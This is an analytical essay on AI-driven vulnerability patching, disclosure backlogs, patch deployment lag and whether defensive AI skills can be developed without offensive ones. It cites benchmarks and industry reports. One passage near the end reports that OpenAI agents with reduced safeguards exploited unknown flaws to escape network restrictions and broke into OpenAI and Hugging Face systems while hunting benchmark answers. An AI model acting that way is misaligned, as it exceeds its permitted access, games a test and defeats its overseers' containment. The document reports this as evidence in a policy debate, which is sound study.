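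The seven finalists together found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The patched flaws were 68% of all those planted and 80% of those found. In the semifinal a year earlier, the teams had found 37% and patched 25%. Patches took 45 minutes on average and ranged in length from one line to more than 300.

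These are combined totals, and a single system did less well. The fourth-placed team, FuzzingBrain, found 28 flaws and patched 14. Six of the 28 were real flaws, meaning they were previously unknown and nobody had planted them. Together, the seven teams found 18 real flaws and wrote 11 patches for real flaws. All 11 patches were for Java programs, although six of the 18 flaws were in C.

DARPA put the cost at about $152 per task. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, this is the average for any success, including a proof that a flaw exists or a correct judgment of someone else's report, so it is not the cost of a patch. Computing and model fees for the final came to $359,000, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one team patched. That figure overstates the cost for an ordinary project, because it includes finding the flaws and having seven teams do the same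 work.

DARPA then offered the finalists up to $10,000 for each important open-source project they helped. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the finalists had found 83 more flaws by March 2026.

### How often the patches are wrong

Zhang and colleagues tested the CodeRover-S agent on 588 flaws that OSS-Fuzz had found. With OpenAI's o3-mini model, the agent stopped the crash in 61% of cases. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, it did so in 72% of a smaller sample of the same flaws.

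The researchers then examined 88 of Gemini's plausible patches and found that only 40 were correct. Some of the incorrect patches handled the crashing input but missed similar inputs, such as text made up entirely of spaces. Others changed parts of the program unrelated to the flaw.

They also tried the agent on 45 publicly disclosed flaws that nobody had fixed yet.

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
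| Unfixed at the start | 45 |
| The agent's patch stopped the crash | 33 |
| The researchers judged the patch correct | 12 |
| Still unfixed, so the researchers submitted the patch | 9 |
| Maintainers accepted the patch | 5 |

Of the 33 patches that stopped the crash, 21 were wrong. Maintainers don't seem to have rejected any of the submitted patches for being wrong. Of the four they didn't accept, two arrived after other people had already fixed the flaws, and two were for projects that nobody was actively maintaining.

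Using a second model to check the patches helped only a little. Claude Sonnet 4 approved all 12 correct patches, but also 9 of the 21 wrong ones. GPT-5 approved 6 to 8 of the wrong ones, depending on its settings, and rejected at least 4 of the correct ones.

All these models date from 2025, and current ones would probably do better. But *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the password-manager company 1Password, found similar problems with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026. The researchers had the models repair six serious and complex flaws, and counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw without wrongly changing what the program did. Both models had low success rates. They often closed only some of the routes to the flaw, or added a fragile check that passed the tests but left the cause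 in place.

The six flaws were chosen for their difficulty, so they don't show how often ordinary patches fail. But the mistakes are the same ones Zhang and colleagues saw in weaker models, and they are consistent with tests by Heldt and colleagues, in which a new exploit sometimes worked after a defender had stopped the first.

AI companies now supply patches themselves. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* promises maintainers a candidate patch whenever the company's tools produce one, and help finishing it. The largest success so far may be at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. It used Claude Mythos and other models to find and fix 423 security bugs in one month, more than in the previous 15 months combined, according to Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This*. That total shows how much a well-staffed team can repair when it controls the code, though not how many of the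 first attempts were wrong.

Proofs could eventually do much of the checking of patches, as they did for Claude's patches in Anthropic's project on 123 open-source libraries. A patch that blocked only one crashing input would have failed that check.

### Finding outruns fixing

AI has improved fastest at finding flaws. On CyberGym, an academic test, the best models found under 20% of the vulnerabilities at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Anthropic's scans of open-source software, part of Project Glasswing, provide the best public record of what happens to flaws after AI finds them.

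Anthropic (2026) reports on its disclosure dashboard that Claude models had produced 37,966 candidate findings by November 2, 2026. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2% of those as real. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records the figures from May, so the two dates can be compared.

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
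|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws that maintainers had patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between the two dates, the share of flaws that had been patched doubled, but the backlog of unpatched flaws nearly tripled. Anthropic reported between six and seven new flaws for every one that maintainers fixed in that period.

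VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is more critical, though VulnCheck also has an interest in the subject because it sells vulnerability data. It counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of findings. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, adds that Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains why 217 is so far below Anthropic's figure of 629. The 217 are findings whose status in the ledger is "fixed", while the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never answered the report. The higher figure is therefore the better estimate of repairs.

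Maintainers had also had less than two months to respond to many of the reports, because the ledger grew from 2,736 entries to 7,349 between September 8 and November 2. In the past, that would usually have been enough time. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which the typical OSS-Fuzz bug was fixed within 5.3 days, although 10% took longer than 90 days.

### The burden on maintainers

The work of checking each AI finding is moving from Anthropic to maintainers. The company says its dashboard figures depend mainly on how fast people can review findings. To get around this limit, it has sent maintainers 3,225 findings without an independent check, in some cases because the maintainers asked for all of them. Since October, projects have also been able to sign up for unreviewed reports from a free scanning service. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* says that many projects already receive more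 reports than they can handle, and it recommends the service only to projects that can keep up.

The reports vary in quality. Curl's developers rejected 19 of the 34 published reports they received from Anthropic as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine, according to VulnCheck. Stenberg, however, considers most of the AI-generated reports that curl now gets to be good. The models also overstate severity. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of its findings as critical or high severity, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. In late October, curl stopped handling low- and medium-severity reports privately, citing an "avalanche" of reports, and it now asks people to post them publicly.

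Checking findings before sending them seems to help. Cornelißen's small project reported 120 flaws to 15 open-source projects, each with evidence maintainers could follow, and 80% now have a fix. But each flaw takes time to check, which is also why Anthropic has a backlog.

### More recorded flaws, and more exploited ones

Organizations published 93,450 CVE records in 2026 up to early November, according to VulnCheck. Zhang and colleagues count 30,927 for all of 2023. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026 alone, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026).

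Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded security flaws, and that this share has hardly changed. If the share holds steady while the number of flaws doubles, attackers exploit about twice as many flaws.

Known attacks on the flaws that Anthropic found have been rarer than usual so far. VulnCheck traced 442 CVE records to the company and knew of attacks on two of those flaws, or 0.45%. The usual rate of 1.4% would have meant about six. But two cases are too few to establish a lower rate, and attackers have had little time to study many of these flaws.

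### Why a public patch helps attackers

When maintainers of open-source software release a patch, anyone can see which lines of code changed. The accompanying advisory usually describes the flaw briefly and lists the affected versions. Defenders need this information to decide whether to update, but attackers can also use it to locate the flaw.

Working out how to exploit a published flaw used to take considerable skill, so many attacks began only after a researcher had published a working demonstration. AI has shortened that delay. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* reports that one of its two authors reproduced several serious published flaws within hours, using the advisories, the projects' change histories and Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model now more than two years old.

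A patch can also suggest that similar flaws exist nearby. In 2025, Microsoft patched a flaw in SharePoint, its file-sharing software. Days later, Chinese state hackers began to exploit a similar flaw that was still unpatched.

A small calculation shows why deployment lag matters so much. Suppose that users patch half of the remaining vulnerable machines every h days. After t days, the share still vulnerable is

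2^(−t/h)

If attackers have a working exploit a days after the patch comes out, the average machine is exposed to it for

(h / ln 2) × 2^(−a/h) days

The table uses invented values for a and h.

| Exploit ready after | Half of remaining machines patched every | Vulnerable when the exploit is ready | Average exposure per machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 30 days | 50% | 22 days |
| 1 day | 30 days | 98% | 42 days |
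| 1 day | 10 days | 93% | 13 days |
| 1 day | 1 day | 50% | 0.7 days |

If AI helps attackers write an exploit in a day instead of a month, average exposure roughly doubles. Users can more than make up for this by installing patches three times as fast. Writing the patch faster doesn't change these numbers, because they measure exposure only after the patch is released. It does shorten the earlier period in which attackers can use the flaw as a zero-day.

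The formula assumes that every machine eventually gets the patch. If 5% never do, attackers can use the exploit against those machines indefinitely.

Anthropic sometimes waits longer before publishing details of a flaw if the patch is unusually hard to deploy. This gives users more time to install the patch, but anyone can still read the changed lines in an open-source project.

### Organizations that patch late

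*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, August 2025) calls companies that lag on security "trailing-edge organizations". Such companies seem common, since only 32% of British businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks.

Murphy and Stone argue that neglecting security has often been a reasonable gamble. Skilled attackers were scarce, so most companies with vulnerabilities weren't worth their time. AI makes attacks cheaper and lets less skilled people carry them out, so attackers can target many more companies. It also shortens the time between a patch's release and the first attacks. A company that only catches up with today's best practice may therefore still install patches too slowly.

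Their main examples predate this kind of AI. In 2017, the WannaCry attack spread to hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw it exploited two months earlier. The same year, attackers stole records on about 148 million Americans from the credit agency Equifax through a flaw in a web programming library. A patch for that flaw was already available.

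Equifax's staff began patching at once and finished within days, but they missed one old web application because the company relied on employees to remember which software ran where. Attackers got in two months later, and Equifax took another 76 days to notice. An earlier audit had recommended automatic patching and a complete inventory of systems, but the company had put neither in place.

An AI system that reads logs and network traffic might have found the forgotten application. It could also identify patches that don't matter to a company because it never uses the affected feature. But every company's network is different, so setting up such a system takes money and skilled people, which these companies lack. Some will invest only after an attack, and Murphy and Stone expect a shortage of security experts if many companies are hit at once.

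The argument is a forecast, without a measurement of how much attacks on such companies have increased. The claim about deployment is well supported, though. According to figures the paper cites from Google's Project Zero, 96.9% of the zero-days Project Zero reported to vendors were fixed by its deadline, so for well-staffed vendors installation was already the slow part. More recently, the ratings agency Moody's found that exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch, Infosecurity Magazine reported in October 2026.

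### Hurried patches and devices that never get one

Companies can't install every patch immediately because an update can interrupt a system they depend on, especially one they wrote themselves or can't easily copy for testing. AI-written patches that quietly change a program's behavior, like some that Mierczuk and colleagues found, would increase this risk. A hospital that has had one bad update may wait longer before installing the next. Rushing also leads to omissions, as it did at Equifax.

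Owners of some devices can't patch them until the manufacturer releases an update. After Heartbleed, people who ran their own web servers could update OpenSSL themselves. But firewalls and industrial control systems often contain a small web server too, and their manufacturers first had to get the repaired version of OpenSSL, rebuild the device's software, test it and send it out. This took weeks, and devices whose manufacturers had gone out of business never got the fix.

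An AI agent could write a patch for such a device, but it usually couldn't install it without the manufacturer's tools or signature. The realistic options are to replace the device or restrict what can connect to it.

### Why few people adopted verified software

Verified programs and safe rewrites also have to reach users, and verified software has a discouraging record of doing so. Researchers spent ten years developing miTLS, a verified program for encrypting web connections, yet far more people use OpenSSL. CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that it translates programs correctly, took six person-years to verify. It is used in a few safety-critical projects, as is the seL4 kernel.

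*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gives several reasons:

- **Incompatibility.** Programs that use OpenSSL would need rewriting to use miTLS, because the two offer different functions.
- **Speed.** CompCert can produce slower programs, since it leaves out aggressive optimizations that nobody has verified.
- **Upkeep.** Every new feature needs a proof and may break old ones.
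- **Unfamiliar code.** Few developers can read or change verified code with confidence. Even its style can be an obstacle, as when Firefox adopted parts of the verified cryptography library HACL*.

AI weakens most of these objections. Agents can repair proofs after each change, as they did for the xv6 kernel, and write wrappers so that a new library accepts the same calls as the old one. Proving existing code correct, as Google DeepMind did with libsignal, avoids the problem altogether.

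AI does less to overcome caution about installing new software. Power companies and hospitals hesitate to install even urgent patches, so they are unlikely to replace a working program just because a new one has been formally verified. Incentives are also a problem, because everyone who uses OpenSSL would benefit from a verified version, while OpenSSL's maintainers would have to do most of the work of reviewing and supporting the new version.

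The verification company Galois argues that defenders will lose if they keep trying to find and patch flaws faster than attackers find them. It calls a proof "the last patch you need". That may be nearly true for a new program, within the limits of its specification, but software already in use will still need patches.

### How far patching favors defenders

A patch directly helps only defenders, but it usually removes just one flaw and shows attackers where that flaw was. Attackers have little time to use that information if users install the patch automatically within a day, but if installation takes months, a faster supply of patches may help attackers.

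Patching therefore helps some defenders much more than others. Browser makers and cloud companies can find a flaw, repair it and update most of their users quickly, and they can afford engineers to catch wrong patches. A volunteer maintainer gets the same AI-written patch but may have no time to review it, and a small manufacturer may have no way to deliver it.

Attackers can respond to a patch by looking for a flaw near the repaired one or by switching to organizations that update slowly. Better patch writing does little for those organizations unless someone else installs the updates, as already happens with cloud services and phones that update automatically.

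## Can defensive skill be developed without offensive skill?

Differential development works only if developers can improve a protective capability without improving dangerous ones just as much. That is difficult with AI, because a model trained to write better proofs is also one that people can ask to break software. The evidence so far suggests that attack and defense are hard to separate inside a model, but easier to separate in its outputs and in the tools people build around it.

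### Where Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability came from

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to hack. They attribute its hacking ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which they say also made the model better at patching.

In March 2026, Anthropic still described Claude Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Anthropic had given the model the flaws it had found in Firefox and asked it to use each one in a real attack that read and wrote a file on the target computer. Several hundred attempts, costing about $4,000, produced two working exploits. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, a next-generation model, it produced 181 working exploits.

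Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that the test gave each model 250 attempts at 50 known flaws. Every attempt started from a crash that somebody had already found, and the test left out Firefox's sandbox. Mythos Preview's 72% success rate therefore doesn't measure its chance of breaking into a real browser. But Opus 4.6 had the same advantages and succeeded less than 1% of the time.

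Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index for its review *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Most of the benchmarks test exploit writing. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, and Epoch AI later found another very large leap with GPT-5.6 Sol, so the jump was not unique to Anthropic's training.

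It is less clear how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. In May 2026, 21 large organizations recorded 262% more high-severity and critical flaws than their 2025 baseline, but they were searching much harder because Project Glasswing provided up to $100 million in credits. On curl, which developers had already scanned with other AI tools, the model found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms.

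Exploit writing thus improved sharply even though Anthropic says it wasn't aiming for this. Outsiders can't verify that, and the phrase "not explicitly" doesn't rule out security problems among the ordinary coding tasks. If Anthropic's account is true, though, a lab can't prevent a model from learning to hack just by not teaching it to.

### Would training on proofs make a model better at hacking?

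The systems that write proofs and translations are mostly general coding models. GPT-6 Sol translated the C programs for Kim and colleagues' equivalence proofs, and Heldt and colleagues had the same model attack and repair software. Mythos Preview wrote equivalence tests for Intel's translation tool. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the stronger models did best with an ordinary coding agent. Proof writing looks less and less like a specialty that a lab could develop in a separate model.

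Extra training on proofs would not necessarily make a model a better hacker. General training may improve both skills while training on proofs improves only one. Researchers could test this by training one copy of a model on proofs and another on the same amount of ordinary code, then having both attempt the same exploits. The evaluations described here all instead compare finished models whose training differed in many ways.

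Developing defensive skill seems likely to produce some offensive skill too. To prove that a program never reads outside an array, a model has to consider which inputs might cause such a read. To translate C into Rust, it has to work out which part of the program frees each block of memory, and the same analysis is used to find use-after-free bugs.

But exploiting a flaw takes much more skill than understanding it. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes ExploitBench, which tests models on 41 old flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. It scores 16 steps, from triggering the flaw to running code of the attacker's choice. Every model could trigger the flaws. Mythos Preview reached the last step on 21 of them, and no other model reached it on any with the same setup.

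The later steps involve tasks such as getting around a sandbox, which a model doesn't need to do when it writes a proof or a translation. On this evidence, I expect training on proofs to help more with finding flaws than with exploiting them.

### When the output reveals a flaw

A skill is dual-use if it also makes a model better at attacking, and an output is dual-use if it helps an attacker who obtains it. The difference matters because defenders can keep outputs private, while anyone who can use the model can use its skills. For example, defenders can withhold a failed proof, a crash or a mismatch between old and new code until they have fixed the flaw behind it.

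Even a specification can be dual-use. Category Labs' C++ code for enforcing the Monad blockchain's reserve rules had a bug that had once crashed a machine on the test network. In June 2026, the company gave Claude Opus 4.8 the faulty code and the design document, and the model missed the bug in repeated trials. The company then supplied a formal specification of the function. Claude first sketched an invalid proof that the code was correct, but it found the bug, without a completed proof, when the company asked it to look for a counterexample.

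The company ran few trials, and newer models sometimes found bugs by reading alone that older models had found only through a proof. Still, the company now writes a specification, asks for counterexamples and fixes the design before attempting the proof. An attacker with the same specification could also ask for counterexamples, so it would be sensible to finish that search before publishing the specification.

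The overlap between defensive and offensive skill is clearest with patches. ExploitBench gives the model both the vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixed it, which puts the model in much the same position as an attacker on the day a fix comes out.

### Do finding, exploiting and patching improve together?

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested the same agents on finding, exploiting and patching flaws. It used 40 flaws from 25 real systems, and companies had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485 for each flaw. One was in Lunary, a platform for AI developers, where a user could delete another user's project because the code never checked who owned it. In the finding task, an agent got the code and had to discover a flaw and demonstrate it. In the exploit task for Lunary, it got a description of the flaw and had to use it to delete a particular project. In the patch task,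 it had to repair the code, which for Lunary took one extra condition in a database command.

Heldt and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2026, using 209 publicly known memory flaws. The best agent found only 12.5% of them, but three commercial coding agents repaired about 90% and exploited far fewer.

| Test | Agent or model | Exploited | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | Codex with o4-mini | 32.5% | 90% |
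| BountyBench | Codex with o3-high | 47.5% | 90% |
| BountyBench | Claude Code | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Heldt and colleagues | GPT-5.3-Codex | 77% | 84% |
| Heldt and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7 | 80% | 57% |
| Heldt and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 96% | 85% |

The two tests aren't comparable, because Heldt and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it reproduced the known failure, which is much easier than taking over a program. Within their test, however, GPT-5.5 exploited 40 more flaws than GPT-5.3-Codex and repaired only three more. So attack skill can improve a lot while repair skill hardly improves, which is the opposite of what differential development aims for.

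The balance also depends on the kind of flaw. Opus 4.7 exploited all 20 use-after-free flaws but repaired only 11. But in two sets of cryptographic tasks, models scored higher on repair than on attack, perhaps because replacing a weak method with a standard one is easier than breaking the weak one.

Heldt and colleagues tested seven systems in private environments they had built, and the systems that were good at attack were not generally good at repair. The correlation between the two scores was about −0.2, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few systems. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max averaged 0.53 out of 1 on attack and zero on repair. Some models may have scored low on attack because they refused to attack, rather than because they were unable to.

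The most encouraging result for differential development comes from comparing Claude Code with BountyBench's simpler agents, which could only type commands. Claude Code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, repaired 87.5% of the flaws and exploited 57.5%. A simpler agent using a reasoning version of the same model repaired at most 60% and exploited 67.5%. The models weren't quite identical, but good tools for editing code seem to have helped with repair and done little for attack. Developers may find it easier to favor defense in the software around a model than in the model itself.

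EVMbench tests agents on 120 flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that control money on a blockchain. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) reports that the benchmark's creators concluded that finding flaws was the main bottleneck, more than repairing or exploiting them. An agent that is told where a flaw is has therefore already passed the hardest step, whether it is attacking or defending.

### Why repair is harder to measure

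Running an exploit shows whether it works, but a patch that stops one exploit may leave other attacks open or simply disable a feature. BountyBench checked each patch against a single exploit, so some of the patches counted in its 90% success rate are probably wrong, as some of CodeRover-S's were.

*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) aims to test whether agents can repair flaws without being told what or where they are. Its 250 tasks use real open-source programs with planted flaws. A file server, for example, may have several functions that let a user read files outside the shared folder. An attacker needs only one of them, but the agent has to fix them all and keep downloads working. A repair passes only if it blocks every test exploit and the program's normal features still work.

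The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 67% of the time. The cheapest, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, passed 58% of the time at 4 cents an attempt. Agents did worst on flaws in logins and in handling untrusted requests, flaws that tools like AddressSanitizer can't detect.

CWE-bench has no attack task, so it can't show whether repair and attack skills improve together. Repair rankings also aren't very stable across tests. GLM-5.3 had the best repair score of the seven systems in Heldt and colleagues' private environments, but the worst of the eleven in CWE-bench.

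Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues had to write exploits to grade the repairs, and anyone who trains a model to write patches faces the same problem. This limits how far patching can be separated from attack. Planted flaws reduce the danger, though, because exploits for them don't work on software that people run.

### The case for teaching AI to attack

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that trying to separate defensive skill from offensive skill is a mistake. They think defenders should build the strongest attacking agents they can, under tight control.

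Their argument, like Murphy and Stone's, starts from the low cost of attacks. An AI agent that tries thousands of targets can make a profit even if most attempts fail, which is hard to dispute. But many of those targets are old systems that nobody patches, and a better attacking agent wouldn't get them patched.

Zhuo and colleagues argue that safeguards can't stop such attacks. Filtering training data doesn't remove a general ability to reason about code, which fits Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview. Refusals and access limits fail once criminals can download a capable model and retrain it. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, issued a warning. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interprets this as the agencies accepting that nobody can now restrict these abilities to well-meaning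 users.

The counterargument is that a delay is still worth having. Epoch AI cites estimates that GLM 5.2, a model anyone can download, had hacking ability between that of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which had come out four to seven months earlier. A few months is enough time for a browser maker to find and fix many flaws, but not for a hospital to replace its old equipment. The delay may also be shrinking. In Heldt and colleagues' private environments, the newer GLM-5.3 scored 0.59 on attack, compared with 0.60 for Claude Opus 5.

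The central premise is that defenders have to predict how attacks will happen, and that only attacking agents can do this at scale. There is good evidence that exploit skill helps defenders. Epoch AI suggests that Mythos Preview raised few false alarms partly because it could write an exploit to check that a flaw was real. Companies also used it to identify which minor flaws an attacker could combine into a serious one. This saves maintainers time, which is the scarcest resource in patching. *ExploitGym* (He, Holz and Song, 2026) likewise calls exploit writing inherently dual-use.

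Proofs and memory-safe languages rule out whole classes of flaws, so defenders who use them have much less need to predict particular attacks. Most software has neither, so for years defenders will still need to test it by attacking it.

Zhuo and colleagues also point out that hacking suits reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from automatic scores, because an exploit either works or fails. But proof checkers produce equally clear results, and no one has to write an attack to get them.

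Developers probably also don't need to train models specifically for hacking. In February 2026, Zhuo and colleagues listed 28.9% as the best score on CyberGym, a benchmark in which models try to reproduce known flaws. Two months later, Mythos Preview had nearly reached the maximum score without explicit training in hacking. Defenders can use the attack skills that general models already have, so the case for adding more is much weaker.

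Zhuo and colleagues' last premise is that developers can contain attacking agents in isolated, closely monitored test networks and use the results to train defensive agents that are safe to release. In July 2026, OpenAI agents running with reduced safeguards used previously unknown flaws to get around network restrictions. According to Heldt and colleagues, the agents broke into OpenAI's own research systems and the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, while looking for the answers to a benchmark. OpenAI's setup may not have met the standard Zhuo and colleagues propose, but few organizations are better equipped to build one that does.

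A purely defensive agent is more plausible. Opus 4.6 came close to this by accident, since it found and fixed flaws well but could hardly exploit them. The difficulty is keeping a model weak at exploitation as it gets more capable.

### How separable each capability is

The table ranks the four capabilities from most to least separable. The order is a judgment, since the direct training experiment is missing.

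| Capability | Can developers train it without attacks? | What attackers can learn from the output |
|---|---|---|
| Proof writing | Yes, a proof checker scores each attempt | Little from a finished proof, more from a failed one or a specification |
| Translation into safe languages | Mostly, by comparing the new program with the old | Almost nothing from the translation, but mismatches can reveal flaws |
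| Patch writing | Only partly, because exploits are needed to test repairs | Where the flaw was |
| Harness writing | Hardly, because the aim is to make programs fail | How to search the same code for flaws |

Proof writing is the easiest of these skills to develop without offensive skill, mainly because developers can train it on mathematics, without any vulnerable code. Translation into memory-safe languages is a close second. Its output is even less useful to attackers than proofs are, but translating requires much the same reasoning about memory as looking for memory flaws.

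Patch writing and harness writing could reasonably swap places in this ranking, because a patch reveals a specific flaw, while a harness only helps people look for one. But a good patch also has to preserve everything else the program does, and attackers don't need that skill. BountyBench's results suggest that better editing tools can improve it without improving offensive skill. A model that gets better at writing harnesses also gets better at finding crashes, whether an attacker or a defender is using it.

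## Should labs speed up the defensive capabilities?

The argument for deliberately speeding up defensive capabilities has five premises:

1. AI will make attacks cheap.
2. Some AI capabilities help defenders more than attackers.
3. Labs can get these capabilities into use sooner than they would otherwise arrive.
4. The protection would come early enough to prevent serious harm.
5. The side effects, such as stronger attacks or faster AI progress in general, would do less harm than the protection prevents.

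There is good evidence that attacks are cheap and that defenses are useful. Most of the disagreement is about how much difference a lab's extra effort would make. It would probably help a lot with shared open-source code that nobody has the money to secure, but only a little with skills that labs are already improving to win customers.

### From Bostrom to defensive acceleration

Bostrom's idea of speeding up protective technologies circulated for years within a fairly small community. In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues turned it into a general principle for technology policy. In *Differential technology development preprint on the concept*, they write that, to their knowledge, theirs is the first academic article to set out the principle comprehensively.

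"Differential Technology Development" starts with the example of clean energy, which governments and companies have deliberately advanced to limit climate change. It names three kinds of technology worth speeding up. A safety technology changes the risky technology, as carbon capture does for a power plant. A defensive technology, such as a seat belt, reduces the harm without changing the risky technology. A substitute does the same job with less risk. In software security, training a model to refuse to write exploits is a safety technology, patches and proofs are defensive, and Rust is a substitute for C.

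The original version of *Differential technology development* (2022) adds that the approach can still help late in the spread of a harmful technology. This matters here because AI systems that can write exploits are already in use.

Anders Sandberg, one of the paper's five authors, wrote a later chapter also called *Differential Technology Development*. In it, he says the approach works best when the protective technology acts directly on the problem, when people can agree on whether it has worked, and when it builds on an existing technical core. Translating a C library into safe Rust does well on all three. Sandberg thinks the approach is less likely to work for general-purpose technologies, because their effects are hard to predict. A better coding model is a general-purpose technology, so his conditions support translating particular libraries more clearly than training better coding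 models.

His clearest example is encryption that can resist quantum computers. Future quantum computers should be able to break nearly all of today's encryption, so engineers are trying to deploy replacements before then. Signal's handshake already uses one.

*My techno-optimism* (2023), an essay by Ethereum blockchain co-founder Vitalik Buterin, gave the idea a new name, "d/acc", and a political purpose. The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential, and "acc" stands for acceleration. Buterin argues that people can govern themselves more freely where defense is easy, because they don't need to submit to a powerful protector, and he credits Switzerland's mountains with some of its success.

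Buterin therefore wants defenses that work without anyone deciding who the good guys are. Proofs and memory-safe libraries meet this condition because anybody can use them. IAPS's *Asymmetry by Design* proposes differential access as a way to give defenders an advantage, but this approach meets the condition less well. In its strictest form, a lab gives its most dangerous capabilities only to selected defenders, so everyone else depends on the lab's choice.

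In his follow-up, *d/acc* (2025), Buterin discusses the criticism he found most compelling, which is that if superintelligent AI is only a few years away, speeding up good technologies won't be enough, and governments also have to slow down dangerous ones. He supports legal liability and, if stronger measures are needed, a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. But he regards both as stopgaps, since a laptop will probably be able to do within five years what only a supercomputer can do now. A pause would give people time to build defenses, including better computer security.

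*AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, narrows the idea to applications of AI. Forethought argues that even if nobody can steer AI progress as a whole, people can influence which applications arrive early, for example by collecting training data or persuading labs to devote computing power to them. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* extends this to joint projects between countries. For cyber defense, *Tipping the Scales* recommends investing in AI research that helps defenders more than attackers.

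### Are attacks getting cheap?

Defenders now have much less time to install a patch after it is published. PentesterLab (2026), which trains security testers, says that finding the change that matters takes minutes and getting an AI explanation takes seconds. If the explanation is wrong, asking again takes almost no effort.

ISRG, the nonprofit that runs the free certificate service Let's Encrypt, makes a similar prediction about neglected software in *Vulns and LLMs*. Working out which programs had fallen behind on security used to take a long time, but ISRG expects attackers to identify them much faster and says attacking them "will become trivial".

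Attacks that are cheap to attempt do not always succeed cheaply. In ExploitBench's tests on Chrome's V8 engine, only Mythos Preview ran code of the attacker's choice. The evidence therefore supports the premise well for neglected programs and for flaws with a public patch, but less well for a modern browser. This is enough for the argument because defenders most need help with neglected code.

Proofs and memory-safe rewrites have the best claim to favoring defenders, since they can remove a whole class of flaws and reveal little to attackers. *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* suggests it would also be "an enormous advantage for the defender" if AI learned to write new code reliably without vulnerabilities. Much AI-written code was still insecure when the essay appeared, partly because models learn from insecure human code.

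Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan sort systems by how easily their owners can verify and patch flaws (*What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, Schneier on Security, 2026). Both are relatively easy for phones, browsers and major internet services. Cars, fridges and electrical transformers are harder to patch. Schneier and Raghavan think defense will probably win eventually, but there may be "a few years of constant hacks" first. If they are right, most of the benefit of speeding up defense comes from shortening those years.

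### Would labs do it anyway?

Labs already have commercial reasons to improve AI coding, and companies will pay for secure software, so extra effort might achieve little. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) describes several ways this could happen: the market may already have taken the best opportunities, a charity's investment may displace one that a company would have made, and better AI may later make today's work trivial to repeat.

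Forethought replies that markets may take a year or two to adjust, and that funders can choose work with weak commercial incentives. Its estimates are judgments rather than measurements, but it thinks people could speed up the most obviously profitable applications by only weeks or months, and some others by many months or even years.

For the skills themselves, the recent history of proofs and translation supports the objection. General coding models overtook more specialized systems without much help. *The Great Refactor* (2025), by the think tank IFP, proposes translating 100 million lines of open-source code into Rust before 2030. IFP sees little sense in building elaborate tools for tasks that are difficult for current models, because it expects better general models to increasingly solve them anyway.

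The objection is much weaker for applying those skills to particular programs. A browser maker benefits from securing its own browser, but securing a free compression library may protect thousands of companies, each of which can wait for somebody else to pay. Economists call this a public goods problem, and IFP argues that it has left critical libraries with very little money for security.

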